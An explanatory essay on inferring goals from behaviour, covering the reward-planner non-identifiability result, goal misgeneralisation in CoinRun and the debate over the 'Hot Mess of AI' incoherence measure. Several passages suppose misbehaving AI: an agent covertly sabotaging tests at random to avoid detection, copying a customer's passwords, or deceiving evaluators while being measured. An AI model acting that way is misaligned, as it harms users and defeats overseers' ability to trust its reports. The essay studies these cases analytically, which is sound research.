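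Armstrong and Mindermann treat a policy π as the result of applying a planner p to a reward function R:

π = p(R)

The reward function represents what the agent wants, and the planner covers how the agent pursues it, including its skills, biases and habits. An observer sees only the policy and has to infer both the planner and the reward function from it.

Take the mouse that always eats the crumb at the entrance, and so shuts itself out from the block of cheese, when it could walk past. At least five combinations of planner and reward produce that choice:

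| How the mouse chooses | Reward for taking the crumb | Reward for walking past | Is taking the crumb a mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks no further than the next mouthful | 1 | 10 | Yes, it costs the mouse 9 |
| Picks the highest reward | 1 | 0 | No |
| Picks the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Yes, it costs the mouse 1 |
| Takes the crumb whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 | No, and walking past wouldn't be either |
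| Looks no further than the next mouthful, and picks the worst | −1 | −10 | No, the block would be worse |

Most people would choose the explanation at the top, that the mouse likes cheese and is short-sighted. The one at the bottom is that it hates cheese, pursues its goals backwards, and escapes the block by luck. Anyone who wanted to help the mouse would need to know which is true, because they should lead a short-sighted mouse past the crumb but keep one that hates cheese away from the block.

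For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy when given that reward, even if it does so by ignoring the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann show that, as a result, an AI system that tries to serve people by inferring their rewards from their behaviour, without assumptions about the planner, can't rule out a loss at least half as large as the worst possible one.

The usual remedy is Occam's razor, the rule that we should prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that specifies the planner and the reward, and argue that the rule doesn't help:

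1. Take the shortest planner and reward that together produce the policy. If we add a short instruction to apply the planner to the reward, we have a program for the policy itself. The policy is therefore at most slightly longer than this pair.
2. From a program for the policy, we can easily build artificial explanations like the three in the middle of the table. One is "follow this policy whatever the reward", with a reward of 0 for everything. Another is "pick the highest reward", with a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does.
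3. These artificial explanations are therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest explanation there is.
4. We can also put a minus sign in front of any planner and its reward. The agent then wants the opposite and pursues it in the opposite way, so it behaves exactly as before.

Suppose the shortest pair takes 1,000 bits and each extra instruction takes 20. The policy then takes at most 1,020 bits, and each artificial explanation takes at most 1,040. The argument assumes a reasonable programming language, because the extra instructions could be long in a contrived one. Armstrong and Mindermann find that penalising computing time as well as length doesn't solve the problem.

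They also conjecture that the explanation people find sensible is much longer than the shortest one. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for various goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible explanation has to state the size of every such bias. People also disagree about what counts as irrational and may change their minds when someone argues with them.

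This conjecture is the weakest part of the argument. Human behaviour is complicated too, and the shortest program for it may well contain something like human desires and human ways of pursuing them. The sensible explanation would then be slightly shorter than the artificial ones. A similar argument would seem to show that physicists can't separate the laws of nature from the universe's starting conditions, because they can always put the whole history of the universe into the laws.

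The minus signs are still a problem. If they add five bits to an explanation's length, and each extra bit halves its probability, the sensible explanation is 32 times as probable as its opposite. Observing more behaviour can't change this ratio, because the two explanations predict the same behaviour in every situation. Choosing between them matters more than choosing between two physical theories that always make the same predictions, because an AI system that is supposed to help people would act on the reward alone. If the reward had the wrong sign, the system would do the opposite of what they want.

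### Extra assumptions and extra environments

Armstrong and Mindermann address this problem by adding "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. People must already share some of these assumptions, because they often agree about what someone else wants and when that person is making a mistake.

One such assumption might be that agents usually do better than chance at getting what they want. Given everything the mouse does, it is then unlikely to hate cheese, because it spends its days finding and eating cheese. But the assumption doesn't exclude a reward of 1 for whatever the mouse does, since the mouse would then succeed perfectly. To exclude that, we would also have to restrict the rewards, for instance to outcomes, as in the replies to the triviality argument. Excluding artificial explanations one at a time doesn't work, because we can combine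 them. For example, the mouse might ignore its rewards in half of all situations and pursue rewards tailored to its behaviour in the rest.

We can also restrict the planners. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent that starts out badly and improves with practice. The paper proves guarantees for some methods of inferring the agent's rewards, and shows that in other cases no guarantee is possible. If our mouse eventually learns to walk past the crumb, this assumption lets us treat the early crumbs as mistakes. But if it never learns, we would wrongly conclude that it prefers the crumb to the block.

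A third reply is to watch the agent in more than one environment. This solves a different problem, which is that two rewards can lead to the same policy even when we know the planner. For example, a mouse might take the same path whether it gets its whole reward on reaching the cheese or gets some for each step closer and loses it again for each step back. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), we can identify the reward, up to a constant, by watching the agent in two environments where its actions have sufficiently different effects. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives methods for choosing the environments so that we need as few demonstrations as possible.

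Armstrong and Mindermann's problem remains however many environments we test the agent in. A mouse that wants the opposite of what we think, and always chooses the actions that serve its goal worst, behaves like an ordinary mouse in every maze.

### When the noise model is wrong

In practice, observers choose a planner, such as the Boltzmann model, and hope it is close enough. In earlier work on misspecified noise models, Skalse and Abate asked which wrong models still lead to the right goal. A follow-up, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), studies how large the error in the inferred goal can get. It measures the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where both rank all policies the same way, to 1, where they rank them in opposite ways.

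A wrong value of β does no harm on this measure, but a tiny error in the observed policy can reverse the inferred goal. Under the Boltzmann model, a mouse that goes to the cheese 50.1 per cent of the time slightly likes it, and one that goes 49.9 per cent of the time slightly dislikes it. Skalse and Abate prove that every model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward has this weakness. This is a worst case, though, and a small error is unlikely to reverse the goal inferred for a mouse that goes to the cheese four times in five.

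An observer's errors about how an agent discounts the future are harder to avoid. Suppose a mouse is equally likely to eat a crumb now or to set off for a block of cheese ten steps away. If each step of delay takes 10 per cent off a reward's value, the block is worth about 2.9 crumbs to the mouse. An observer who assumes 20 per cent will conclude it is worth 9.3. If we then put the block next to a pile of five crumbs, the mouse will go for the crumbs, and the observer will call that a mistake.

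Skalse and Abate prove in a later paper that however small the error in the discount rate, or in our beliefs about what the agent's actions lead to, the distance between the inferred and the real reward function can be 0.5 or more. They had originally presumed that a nearly correct discount rate would give nearly correct results. A wrong discount rate does less harm if we know that the agent's goal is a single event, because the rate then doesn't affect which policies are best.

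The way people discount future rewards raises a further difficulty. Many people would choose £100 today over £110 tomorrow, but £110 in 31 days over £100 in 30. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that the behaviour of agents that discount this way generally doesn't reveal enough about their rewards to work out which policy would be best for them.

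### Predicting an agent whose goal we know

Bellot and colleagues show that even if we know an agent's goal, and the agent makes no mistakes by its own standards, we may still be unable to predict what it will do in a new environment.

They imagine a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, here A and B, and wants as many patients as possible to recover. It has learned exactly how well each treatment works for the patients it has seen. Now a hospital uses it for patients who also take a second drug, which brings everyone's blood pressure to a level that only two fifths of the earlier patients had. Bellot and colleagues construct two models of the world that agree completely about the earlier patients:

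| Patients | Recover with A | Recover with B |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier patients, on both models | 40% | 60% |
| Patients on the second drug, if the AI has model 1 | 20% | 80% |
| Patients on the second drug, if the AI has model 2 | 80% | 40% |

The AI will choose B if it has model 1 and A if it has model 2, and its past behaviour doesn't show which model it has. The models can differ because the other three fifths of the earlier patients never had the new blood pressure, so nobody has seen how the treatments would work for them at that pressure.

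Bellot and colleagues derive a condition for when a prediction is possible. Write z for the new blood pressure. In this simple case, with all probabilities taken from the earlier patients, we can be sure that the AI won't choose A if:

P(z and recovery, with B) > P(z and recovery, with A) + P(not z, with A)

The left side is B's success rate if B fails for everyone whose blood pressure the drug changes. The right side is A's success rate if A works for all of those people. In the example, the left side is 0.4 and the right side is 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8, so we can't exclude A. If 90 per cent of the earlier patients had already had the new blood pressure, and the recovery figures were 0.7 for B and 0.3 for A, the left side would be 0.7 and the right side 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4, so the condition would hold.

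Watching the AI in more environments makes prediction easier. But if the AI knows that something about the patients has changed and we don't know what it thinks the change is, we can't exclude any choice. Prediction also becomes harder if the AI's beliefs about the earlier patients are slightly wrong, or if it pursues its own idea of health. In that last case, we can still learn something about what it will do from its behaviour if we know that its idea mostly agrees with ours, but not if we know nothing about how the two are related.

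Suppose the AI gives A to a patient on the second drug, and the patient gets worse. The AI may have model 2 and want the patient to recover, or it may have model 1 and want something else. Its record with the earlier patients may fit both explanations equally well.

### The agent that ran past the coin

Sometimes an apparent mistake shows that we attributed the wrong goal to the agent. The best-known example is the CoinRun agent in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) rewarded only for reaching the coin. When they put the coin in random places, the agent ran past it, but still avoided enemies and obstacles skilfully on its way to the end of the level. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses this example to explain how AI systems can acquire unintended goals.

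If the agent's goal was to reach the coin, it made the same mistake in level after level while doing everything else well, whereas it made no mistake if its goal was to move right. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, as opposed to a failure of capability, in which an agent stops doing anything sensible in a new environment.

The success rate alone would have been misleading, because an agent that runs through a level often hits the coin by accident. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent. The small difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava, though its success rate alone might suggest that it was seeking the coin with mediocre skill.

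To separate a wrong goal from a lack of ability, Langosco and colleagues used Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents with devices. In a small grid, they treated each accessible square as a possible goal. One policy kept going to where the goal had been during training, and the comparison gave it a 0.9999 probability of being an agent. Another got stuck when it started from a new place, and its probability was 0.07. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a simpler check. It confirms that its agents do well in levels where the intended and suspected goals call for the same behaviour, then scores them on the suspected goal in levels where the two conflict.

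Both methods need a list of candidate goals, and "move right" wasn't the only one that fitted the CoinRun agent. It might have wanted to reach the wall at the end, or it might have wanted the coin and falsely believed that the coin was always by that wall. Either way, it would have had a reason to stop there. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got that far. But the part of the system that had learned to estimate future rewards gave its highest values to positions next to the wall, so there were signs of two different goals within one system.

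In another test, researchers trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. This is a mistake if the agent was supposed to find lines and a success if it was supposed to find yellow things, and its training was consistent with both goals.

More varied training helps. The CoinRun agent did much better when just 2 per cent of the training levels had the coin in a random place. When *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread over the last fifth of each level, the agent learned to find coins anywhere.

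But this works only if the trainers can tell whether the agent has reached the goal. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI that answers questions about the weather. Its developers can check its answers about temperature but not about sunshine, which they don't observe. An AI that reports what it believes and one that says whatever its evaluators would accept may both get full marks in training. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training strategy that relies only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce the honest one, even if the feedback is always correct.

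### Agency and frames of reference

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue more generally that we can only say whether a system is an agent relative to a frame of reference. They start from a common account in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to what it encounters. They argue that whether a system meets each of these conditions depends on a choice the observer makes. For example, we may count a stick someone is holding as part of the person or as part of their surroundings. A fixed policy that responds differently to different inputs is adaptive if we count those responses as adaptation, but not if we count only changes to the policy itself.

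Their example for goals is a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees. When its owner turns the dial to 18, the thermostat is making a mistake if its goal is to match the dial, but working perfectly if its goal is to keep the room at 20 degrees. The second goal is better for predicting what the thermostat will do, but the owner has to assume the first to see that it needs repair.

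The claim that a system made a mistake is therefore incomplete until we say which goal we are attributing to it, and what we count as the system and its options. Some answers are still better than others. A train's speed also depends on the frame of reference, but once we have chosen a frame, we can be wrong about the speed. Similarly, once we have fixed the candidate goals and a noise model, it is a matter of fact that "move right" predicts the CoinRun agent's behaviour better than "get the coin" does.

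Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, but their argument shows only that we have to choose one, not that all choices are equally good. They leave open how to choose well, but mention the criterion that Dennett's work suggests, which is to prefer the frame that best predicts or explains the system's behaviour. That criterion favours "move right" for the CoinRun agent. It doesn't distinguish a short-sighted mouse that likes cheese from a backwards one that hates it, because both descriptions predict the same steps. To choose between them, we have to assume something about how agents generally pursue their goals, and justify that assumption by something other than its fit with the mouse's behaviour.

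## Random and systematic failure in language models

The CoinRun agent ran past the coin in level after level. This regularity was the main reason to think it was pursuing a different goal. If it had missed the coin in a different way each time, most people would have called it clumsy. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, apply the same idea to language models. They run a model many times on one task and measure how much of its error stays the same from run to run and how much varies. They treat consistent error as a sign that the model is pursuing the wrong goal, and varying error as a sign that it isn't consistently pursuing any goal.

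### Bias and variance

Suppose the shortest route through a maze takes 12 steps, and we ask two models ten times each how long it is. One answers 15 every time. The other answers 7, 9, 9, 11, 11, 13, 13, 15, 15 and 17. The average squared distance from 12 is 9 for both models. But the first model makes the same error every time, while the second model's errors average zero.

The bias-variance decomposition, a standard tool in statistics, separates these two kinds of error:

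average of (answer − truth)² = (average answer − truth)² + average of (answer − average answer)²

Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is the distance from the average answer to the truth, and variance measures how widely the answers spread around their own average. The model that always answers 15 has a squared bias of 9 and no variance. The other model's answers average exactly 12, so it has no bias and a variance of 9. Hägele and colleagues define error incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance:

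Error incoherence = Variance / Error

Error incoherence is 0 for the model that always answers 15 and 1 for the other. A third model whose answers averaged 14, with a variance of 5, would also have an error of 9, and its error incoherence would be 5/9, or about 0.56.

Statisticians mostly use the decomposition to study training methods, by training a model many times and comparing the results. Hägele and colleagues instead keep the model fixed and vary the random sampling of its words and, in some tests, the worked examples in its prompt.

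We can't average the answers B and D to a multiple-choice question, so Hägele and colleagues treat each answer as a list of probabilities, one per option. They mainly compare these lists by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Squared differences gave similar results and are easier to work with by hand, so this example uses them. Suppose the right answer is A. A model that always answers B has an error of 2, all of it bias. A model that spreads its answers evenly over B, C and D also has an error of 2, made up of a squared bias of 1.33 and a variance of 0.67. Its error incoherence is only 0.33, even though its answers are as random as they can be without ever being right, because never choosing A counts as a consistent error.

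On a pass-or-fail task, a mouse scores 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. A mouse that gets it four times in five has an error of 0.2, made up of a squared bias of 0.04 and a variance of 0.16, so its error incoherence is 0.16/0.2 = 0.8. A mouse that gets it one time in five has an error incoherence of 0.2. So on a single pass-or-fail task, error incoherence is the success rate. Over many such tasks, it is the chance that a failure picked at random would become a success if the model tried again.

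Two models can therefore have the same overall success rate but different error incoherence. Suppose each model attempts two tests many times and passes half of its attempts. A model that always passes one test and always fails the other has an error incoherence of 0, while a model that passes each test half the time has an error incoherence of 0.5.

### Longer reasoning and more scattered errors

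In the summer of 2025, Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The models answered graduate-level science questions from the GPQA benchmark and 5,700 general-knowledge questions from the MMLU benchmark. They also attempted 500 programming tasks from SWE-bench, in which an agent fixes a problem in real software and unit tests check the result. Other questions covered safety, such as how a model would feel about being disconnected.

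The models attempted each question or task at least 30 times. For GPQA and MMLU, they made three attempts with each of ten sets of worked examples. In the main results, the Anthropic and OpenAI models gave a probability for every option, so uncertainty could appear in the probabilities without a model having to pick an option at random.

Hägele and colleagues then sorted the questions by how long a model reasoned about them, or by how many actions it took, and divided them into equal groups. Error incoherence rose with the amount of reasoning or number of actions for every model and type of task. In one extreme example, Sonnet 4 switched between two opposite answers almost every time they asked it the same question about being disconnected.

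Models reason longer about harder questions and make more mistakes on them, but that doesn't necessarily make the mistakes more scattered, since a model could get a hard question wrong in the same way every time. Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same question. They divided the attempts at each GPQA question into those with more reasoning than the median and those with less, and did the same for SWE-bench with the number of actions. The longer attempts were about as successful as the shorter ones, but their error incoherence was much higher.

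This is the paper's strongest result, but it doesn't show that long reasoning *causes* scattered errors. A model that is unsure may both reason for longer and give different answers. When Hägele and colleagues used the models' settings to allow more reasoning, error incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. They suspect that a larger allowance gives a model more chances to go back and correct itself.

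Averaging several answers had a larger effect. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to every GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while bias stayed the same. If half of a model's error is variance, averaging four answers cuts the variance to a quarter and lowers error incoherence from 0.5 to 0.2. But an agent can't average several attempts at an irreversible action, such as deleting a database.

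### Larger models

The results for model size are mixed. Hägele and colleagues compared Qwen3 models of different sizes on MMLU questions, which they grouped by how long the largest model reasoned about them. Larger models made fewer errors in every group. Error incoherence fell with size on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar rise on the hardest MMLU questions, but Meta's Llama 3 models didn't.

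Error incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from variance, can rise even when bias and variance both fall. Suppose a smaller model has a squared bias of 4 and a variance of 4, and a larger model has a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 2. The larger model's total error is 3 instead of 8, but its error incoherence is 0.67 instead of 0.5. In the Qwen3 family, bias shrank with model size at about the same rate in every group of questions, while variance shrank more slowly on the hard ones.

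For a more controlled test, Hägele and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to imitate an optimiser. The optimiser tries to find the lowest point of a four-dimensional bowl that is much steeper in some directions than in others. It starts at a random point and repeatedly takes a step of fixed length in the steepest downhill direction. The training data came from 20,000 of these descents, each 4,096 steps long. The transformers had between about 47,000 and 5 million parameters. They received each position as a string of digits and had to output the next step in the same form.

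Hägele and colleagues then had each transformer descend on its own for 2,048 steps from 4,096 starting points. Larger transformers got closer to the bottom. As size increased, bias shrank much faster than variance, so variance made up a growing share of the error. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the models learn the right objective before they can pursue it reliably over many steps.

But variance has a different meaning in this experiment. The transformers always wrote the most probable digit, so two runs from the same point would be identical, and the variance comes from comparing different starting points. A transformer that always strays left from one side of the bowl and right from the other would have high variance, even though its mistakes recur every time and so aren't slips in the sense used for the mouse.

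### The survey behind the idea

The name "hot mess" comes from a blog post by Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023), a co-author of the paper, who doubted that more intelligent systems pursue their goals more single-mindedly. He observed that people, apparently the most intelligent creatures on the planet, constantly undermine their own plans.

To test this, Sohl-Dickstein recruited 14 scientists who had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or, most commonly, both. Four of them listed a total of 60 machine-learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and organisations. Five people ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. None of the rankers knew the hypothesis. They judged coherence by how well a single fixed utility function explains the entity's behaviour, how well the behaviour fits a consistent set of goals, and how little the entity undermines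 itself.

Among living creatures, organisations and machine-learning models alike, the more intelligent ones tended to rank as less coherent. The rankers largely agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence. Sohl-Dickstein calls the survey a pilot and suggests that people may see clever beings as incoherent because they don't understand those beings' reasons.

The three parts of the question also needn't have the same answer. A person with many complicated goals doesn't fit a simple utility function, but may pursue those goals without undermining any of them. One reader of the post noted that an amoeba can hardly behave incoherently, because it can do so little. The survey is therefore better evidence of how people use the word "coherent" than of how intelligence affects the pursuit of goals.

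A less coherent agent can be more effective than a more coherent one. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that an agent's effectiveness is roughly its raw ability multiplied by the fraction of that ability it applies coherently. An agent with an ability of 10 that applies 90 per cent of it has an effectiveness of 9, while one with an ability of 100 that applies only 30 per cent has an effectiveness of 30. A footnote to the post restates the hypothesis in terms of bias and variance, and the later paper tests that version.

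### What counts as incoherent

The paper drew criticism soon after it appeared. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that the technical meaning of "incoherence" has little to do with the ordinary one. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question is perfectly coherent by the paper's definition. In a comment on the post, one of the paper's authors agreed that the name had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as more precise. The author distinguished this from how few errors a model makes, and from whether the errors *within* one run are related. The conference abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* uses "incoherence", while the revised paper uses "error-incoherence".

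*Latent Coherence* (2026) uses "incoherence" in almost the opposite sense. It checks whether a model's probability judgements are consistent with one another, and asks some of the questions in three wordings. It calls inconsistency that varies with the wording "noise", and reserves "incoherence" for inconsistency that persists under every wording.

The critical post also uses the example of a hypothetical model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 to question whether high error incoherence is reassuring. Sohl-Dickstein replied that this would be a much better position, because any unintended goal the model pursued would be inconsistent between runs and over time.

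But if we take the smaller number as the squared bias, a model that fails one run in a thousand on a pass-or-fail task would have almost exactly these figures. Its error incoherence is 0.999 even if it fails in the same way every time, for example by carrying out the same careful plan to copy a customer's passwords. In multiple-choice questions, an accurate model's error incoherence also depends little on whether its mistakes form a pattern. Using squared differences, a model that is right 90 per cent of the time and otherwise always answers B has an error incoherence of 0.90. If it spreads its mistakes evenly over three wrong options, the figure is 0.93.

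### Consistent errors without a wrong goal

The same post argues that bias caused by a lack of ability is different from bias caused by a propensity. The smallest transformers stopped making progress towards the bottom of the bowl because they couldn't follow the optimiser any further, and it would be odd to say they were aiming for the places where they got stuck. Sohl-Dickstein found the distinction confusing, since a lack of ability can itself produce a tendency, and asked whether "propensity" was supposed to mean "intention".

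The behavioural definition lets us draw the distinction without looking for an intention inside the model. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) reports that language models repeat the same mistakes on particular inputs. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, for example, repeatedly got 35 × 43 wrong. If it gives the right product when given a calculator, it made the error because it couldn't multiply, since a model whose goal was the wrong product would have a reason to ignore the calculator.

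Hägele and colleagues divide bias further, into the model's average departure from its training objective and that objective's departure from what the designers intended. They think the second part was negligible in their tasks. But this division doesn't separate inability from a different goal, because bad multiplication and running past the coin would both count as departures from the training objective.

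Mistakes in the tasks can also look like bias. The calculation treats every answer key as correct, so if a key is wrong, a model that always gives the right answer looks consistently wrong. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, excluded 24 of the 50 airline tasks in a popular customer-service benchmark for AI agents because earlier researchers had found errors in them.

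### Varied means to one wrong end

Another objection, from a comment on the critical post, is that a capable agent often has good reason to vary its behaviour. A good poker player bluffs unpredictably, and a good searcher doesn't look in the same place every time. Counting variety as incoherence could therefore make very skilful behaviour look incoherent.

Whether the objection applies depends on what we measure. The multiple-choice tests score only a model's final answer, so reaching the same wrong answer by different routes doesn't affect the result. Sohl-Dickstein and his colleagues revised their summary to say that the measure doesn't concern how consistent *successful* runs are. But failures can also differ in their details and still serve the same goal.

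Suppose a programming agent has the goal of making its employer's software fail. Ten unit tests check its work, and in every run it breaks one at random so that nobody notices a pattern. Each test passes nine times in ten, so the agent's error incoherence is 0.9. If it broke the same test every time, its error incoherence would be 0. If we score only whether the software passes all ten tests, both versions of the agent fail every time and have an error incoherence of 0.

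MEG depends in the same way on which variables we include. This matters a great deal here because, on a behavioural definition, among the best signs of a goal is reaching the same end by different means, as the mouse does when someone moves the bar.

Variation in the details an agent enters into its tools often does no harm, either. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) gave agents the same task repeatedly and compared how they used software tools. On a scale where 1 means complete agreement between runs, the agents scored 0.87 for choosing the same tools in the same order and 0.69 for entering the same details into them. Variation in these details was not significantly related to success, but agents with consistent sequences of tools got 90.2 per cent of their results right, compared with 61.2 per cent for those with inconsistent sequences.

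### Conclusions that outrun the results

The paper's abstract says that larger, more capable models are more incoherent "in several settings". The critical post calls this technically true but selective in its emphasis. It notes that in four of the five groups of questions, error incoherence in the Gemma 3 family fell as model size increased.

Sohl-Dickstein disagreed, and counted a clear rise with intelligence in two of the three main settings, the survey of people's opinions and the small transformers. The third setting, the only one with actual language models, gave mixed results, so the evidence on size is weak in either direction. In a summary published after the criticism, Hägele and colleagues call the relationship "inconsistent" and describe the effect of longer tasks as their most robust finding. Sohl-Dickstein also apologised for the original summary, saying it had been put together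 far more hastily than the paper.

The critics also reject a theoretical argument in the paper, that almost no dynamical systems (systems that move from state to state by some rule) optimise a fixed goal, so we shouldn't expect a language model to do so without a lot of work. They reply that almost no dynamical systems write grammatical English either, yet language models do, because their developers trained them to. Sohl-Dickstein accepted this and said it was the point, since every useful property takes work. That is true, but it is no reason to think that pursuing a goal consistently takes more work than other properties, and developers are working hard to build agents that can finish long tasks.

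*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* argues that even if one accepts the paper's definition, the experiments don't settle its conclusion, because the results also fit a hypothesis that has nothing to do with the particular models tested. The arithmetic of pass-or-fail tasks gives some support to this caution. Two models with the same number of failures can differ in error incoherence only because one fails mainly on a few tasks and the other fails occasionally on many. That difference can depend as much on which tasks happen to be in the benchmark as on how the models work.

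### From consistency to goals

Newer models still behave inconsistently. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 165 general research tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. They ran every task five times. Where p is the share of successful runs on a task, they measured consistency as:

(2p − 1)²

An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1 for consistency, and one that succeeds in either one or four runs out of five scores 0.36. All the models scored low, and the newest ones didn't reliably do better on both sets of tasks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models know more ways to solve a task. The agents tended to take similar kinds of action in every run but in a different order. Rabanser and colleagues didn't measure error incoherence, so these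 results don't show whether the newer models' *errors* have become more scattered.

A model can be consistently wrong. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) examined four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. In 61 combinations of a model and a hard task, the model behaved consistently from run to run, and in 52 of those it was wrong. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) found an association between how consistently models apply concepts and how vulnerable they are to known medical mistakes, but only when comparing different models. Within a single model, consistency on a particular concept didn't predict where the model would be vulnerable.

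A consistent error is a reason to investigate. It may come from a different goal, but also from an inability, a false belief or a mistake in the answer key. Scattered errors are some evidence against a stable wrong goal, provided we have measured the outcome the model would be pursuing. The model could still adopt a wrong goal in only a few runs and pursue it competently until each run ends.

They also don't rule out a goal that the model acts on only outside tests. Sohl-Dickstein argued that a deceptive system would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome we don't want. That holds only if the measurements include the situations in which the system stops pretending. According to the critical post, such a system would look friendly for as long as anyone was measuring.

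*the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* suggests how to investigate scattered errors in long tasks. An agent may lose track of something it read thousands of words earlier, or never look for information it could easily have found. It may also take everything into account and still choose the harmful action because its values are wrong. The post proposes repeating the important information just before the decision and, if the agent still chooses badly, giving it an explicit way to ask for more information before it acts. Only failures that remain after both changes would count as evidence of wrong values. The author expects lost context to explain most of the scattered errors but hasn't tested this. Some of the remaining failures could still come from a lack of ability, so it would be worth making the task easier too.

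## When a system that makes mistakes can still be called aligned

Suppose tests trace all of an agent's failures to lost context, poor arithmetic or false beliefs, and none to wrong values. The agent may still count as aligned under the definition in Paul Christiano's *Clarifying “AI alignment”* (2018), which says an AI system is aligned with its operator when it is *trying* to do what the operator wants. Christiano compares such a system to a human assistant who does their best and sometimes gets things wrong. In a 2021 interview for the podcast AXRP, Christiano calls this kind of alignment intent alignment. The person or organisation that the system acts for is its principal.

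An assistant might buy apples because it believes its principal likes them, when the principal prefers oranges. Christiano would call this assistant aligned, because it is trying to get what its principal wants and is only wrong about what that is. A stricter definition would require it to be trying to buy oranges. Christiano thinks that definition is defensible but likes it less, because it includes many problems that are less urgent and probably need quite different techniques.

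We can test for this kind of alignment by correcting the assistant's information. If we tell the assistant that its principal prefers oranges, it will switch to oranges if it wants to please its principal, but keep buying apples if it just wants apples. Christiano adds that an aligned system would try to find out what its principal prefers, so we could check whether the assistant ever asks.

One reader of Christiano's post wondered which systems count as trying to do what their user wants. A system might infer the user's wants by a fixed, hand-written procedure that usually works but misses the user's objection to simulating minds that suffer. The test of correction gives a reasonable answer for this case. If the system changes course when the user explains the objection, it had a false belief about the user. If nothing the user says can change what the procedure recommends, "do whatever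 the procedure recommends" describes the system's goal better.

### The behavioural objective

The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger defines intent alignment in a way that depends more directly on behaviour. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), which Hubinger co-wrote, defines a system's behavioural objective as the objective it appears to be optimising, or more exactly, the one that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover from its behaviour. In *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*, Hubinger imagines recovering this objective from infinite data and then finding the best policy for it. The system is intent aligned if that policy would do nothing that people would judge bad or dangerous.

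This definition ignores mistakes because it concerns what would happen if something pursued the system's goal perfectly. It can therefore be stricter than Christiano's. Suppose an assistant manages a diary, and the goal that best fits its behaviour is to have as few clashes as possible. So far it has only moved meetings around sensibly. But the best policy for that goal is to cancel every meeting, so the assistant isn't intent aligned in Hubinger's sense, even if it would never find that policy itself.

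A reader objected that nobody knows what perfect inverse reinforcement learning would be. It might assume a perfect agent or one with biases, and it needs some way to choose between goals that fit the data equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that infinite data wouldn't settle this. For the diary assistant, we would have to decide whether the two clashes it left in place last week were slips or a sign that it has some goal besides removing clashes.

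### From good behaviour to alignment

In November 2025, Hubinger's *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* described most current language models as "pretty well aligned" in spite of some known issues, while remaining very worried about future ones. On a behavioural definition, the simplest argument for calling an imperfect system aligned goes like this:

1. The system systematically selects the actions that serve its principal.
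2. When it does something else, it is making a mistake.
3. So it is trying to do what its principal wants, which makes it aligned.

The conclusion follows if having a goal just means systematically selecting the actions that serve it. But the premises cover everything the system does or would do, and we have only a limited record of its behaviour, much of it from tests.

Averages can hide rare but serious failures. A policy that always does the wrong thing in one kind of situation, which comes up once in a million uses, has a success rate of 99.9999 per cent. If every use is a choice between two options and the stakes are always equal, its MEG is about 0.000015 nats below the maximum of 0.69. Yet the rare situation may matter more than all the others together. If an ordinary use is worth £1 and the rare failure costs £10 million, a million uses lose about £9 million.

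The exceptions may not be slips either. Suppose the system has handled ten million situations, ten of them of the rare kind, and has failed in those ten and nowhere else. If we describe it as helpful but prone to slip once in a million uses, it is a coincidence that all ten failures fell in the rare kind of situation, whereas "helpful except in the rare kind of situation" predicts all ten. This second description saves about 21 bits per failure, or 214 bits in total, so by Steiner's measure of competence it is the better one if we can specify the exception in fewer than 214 bits.

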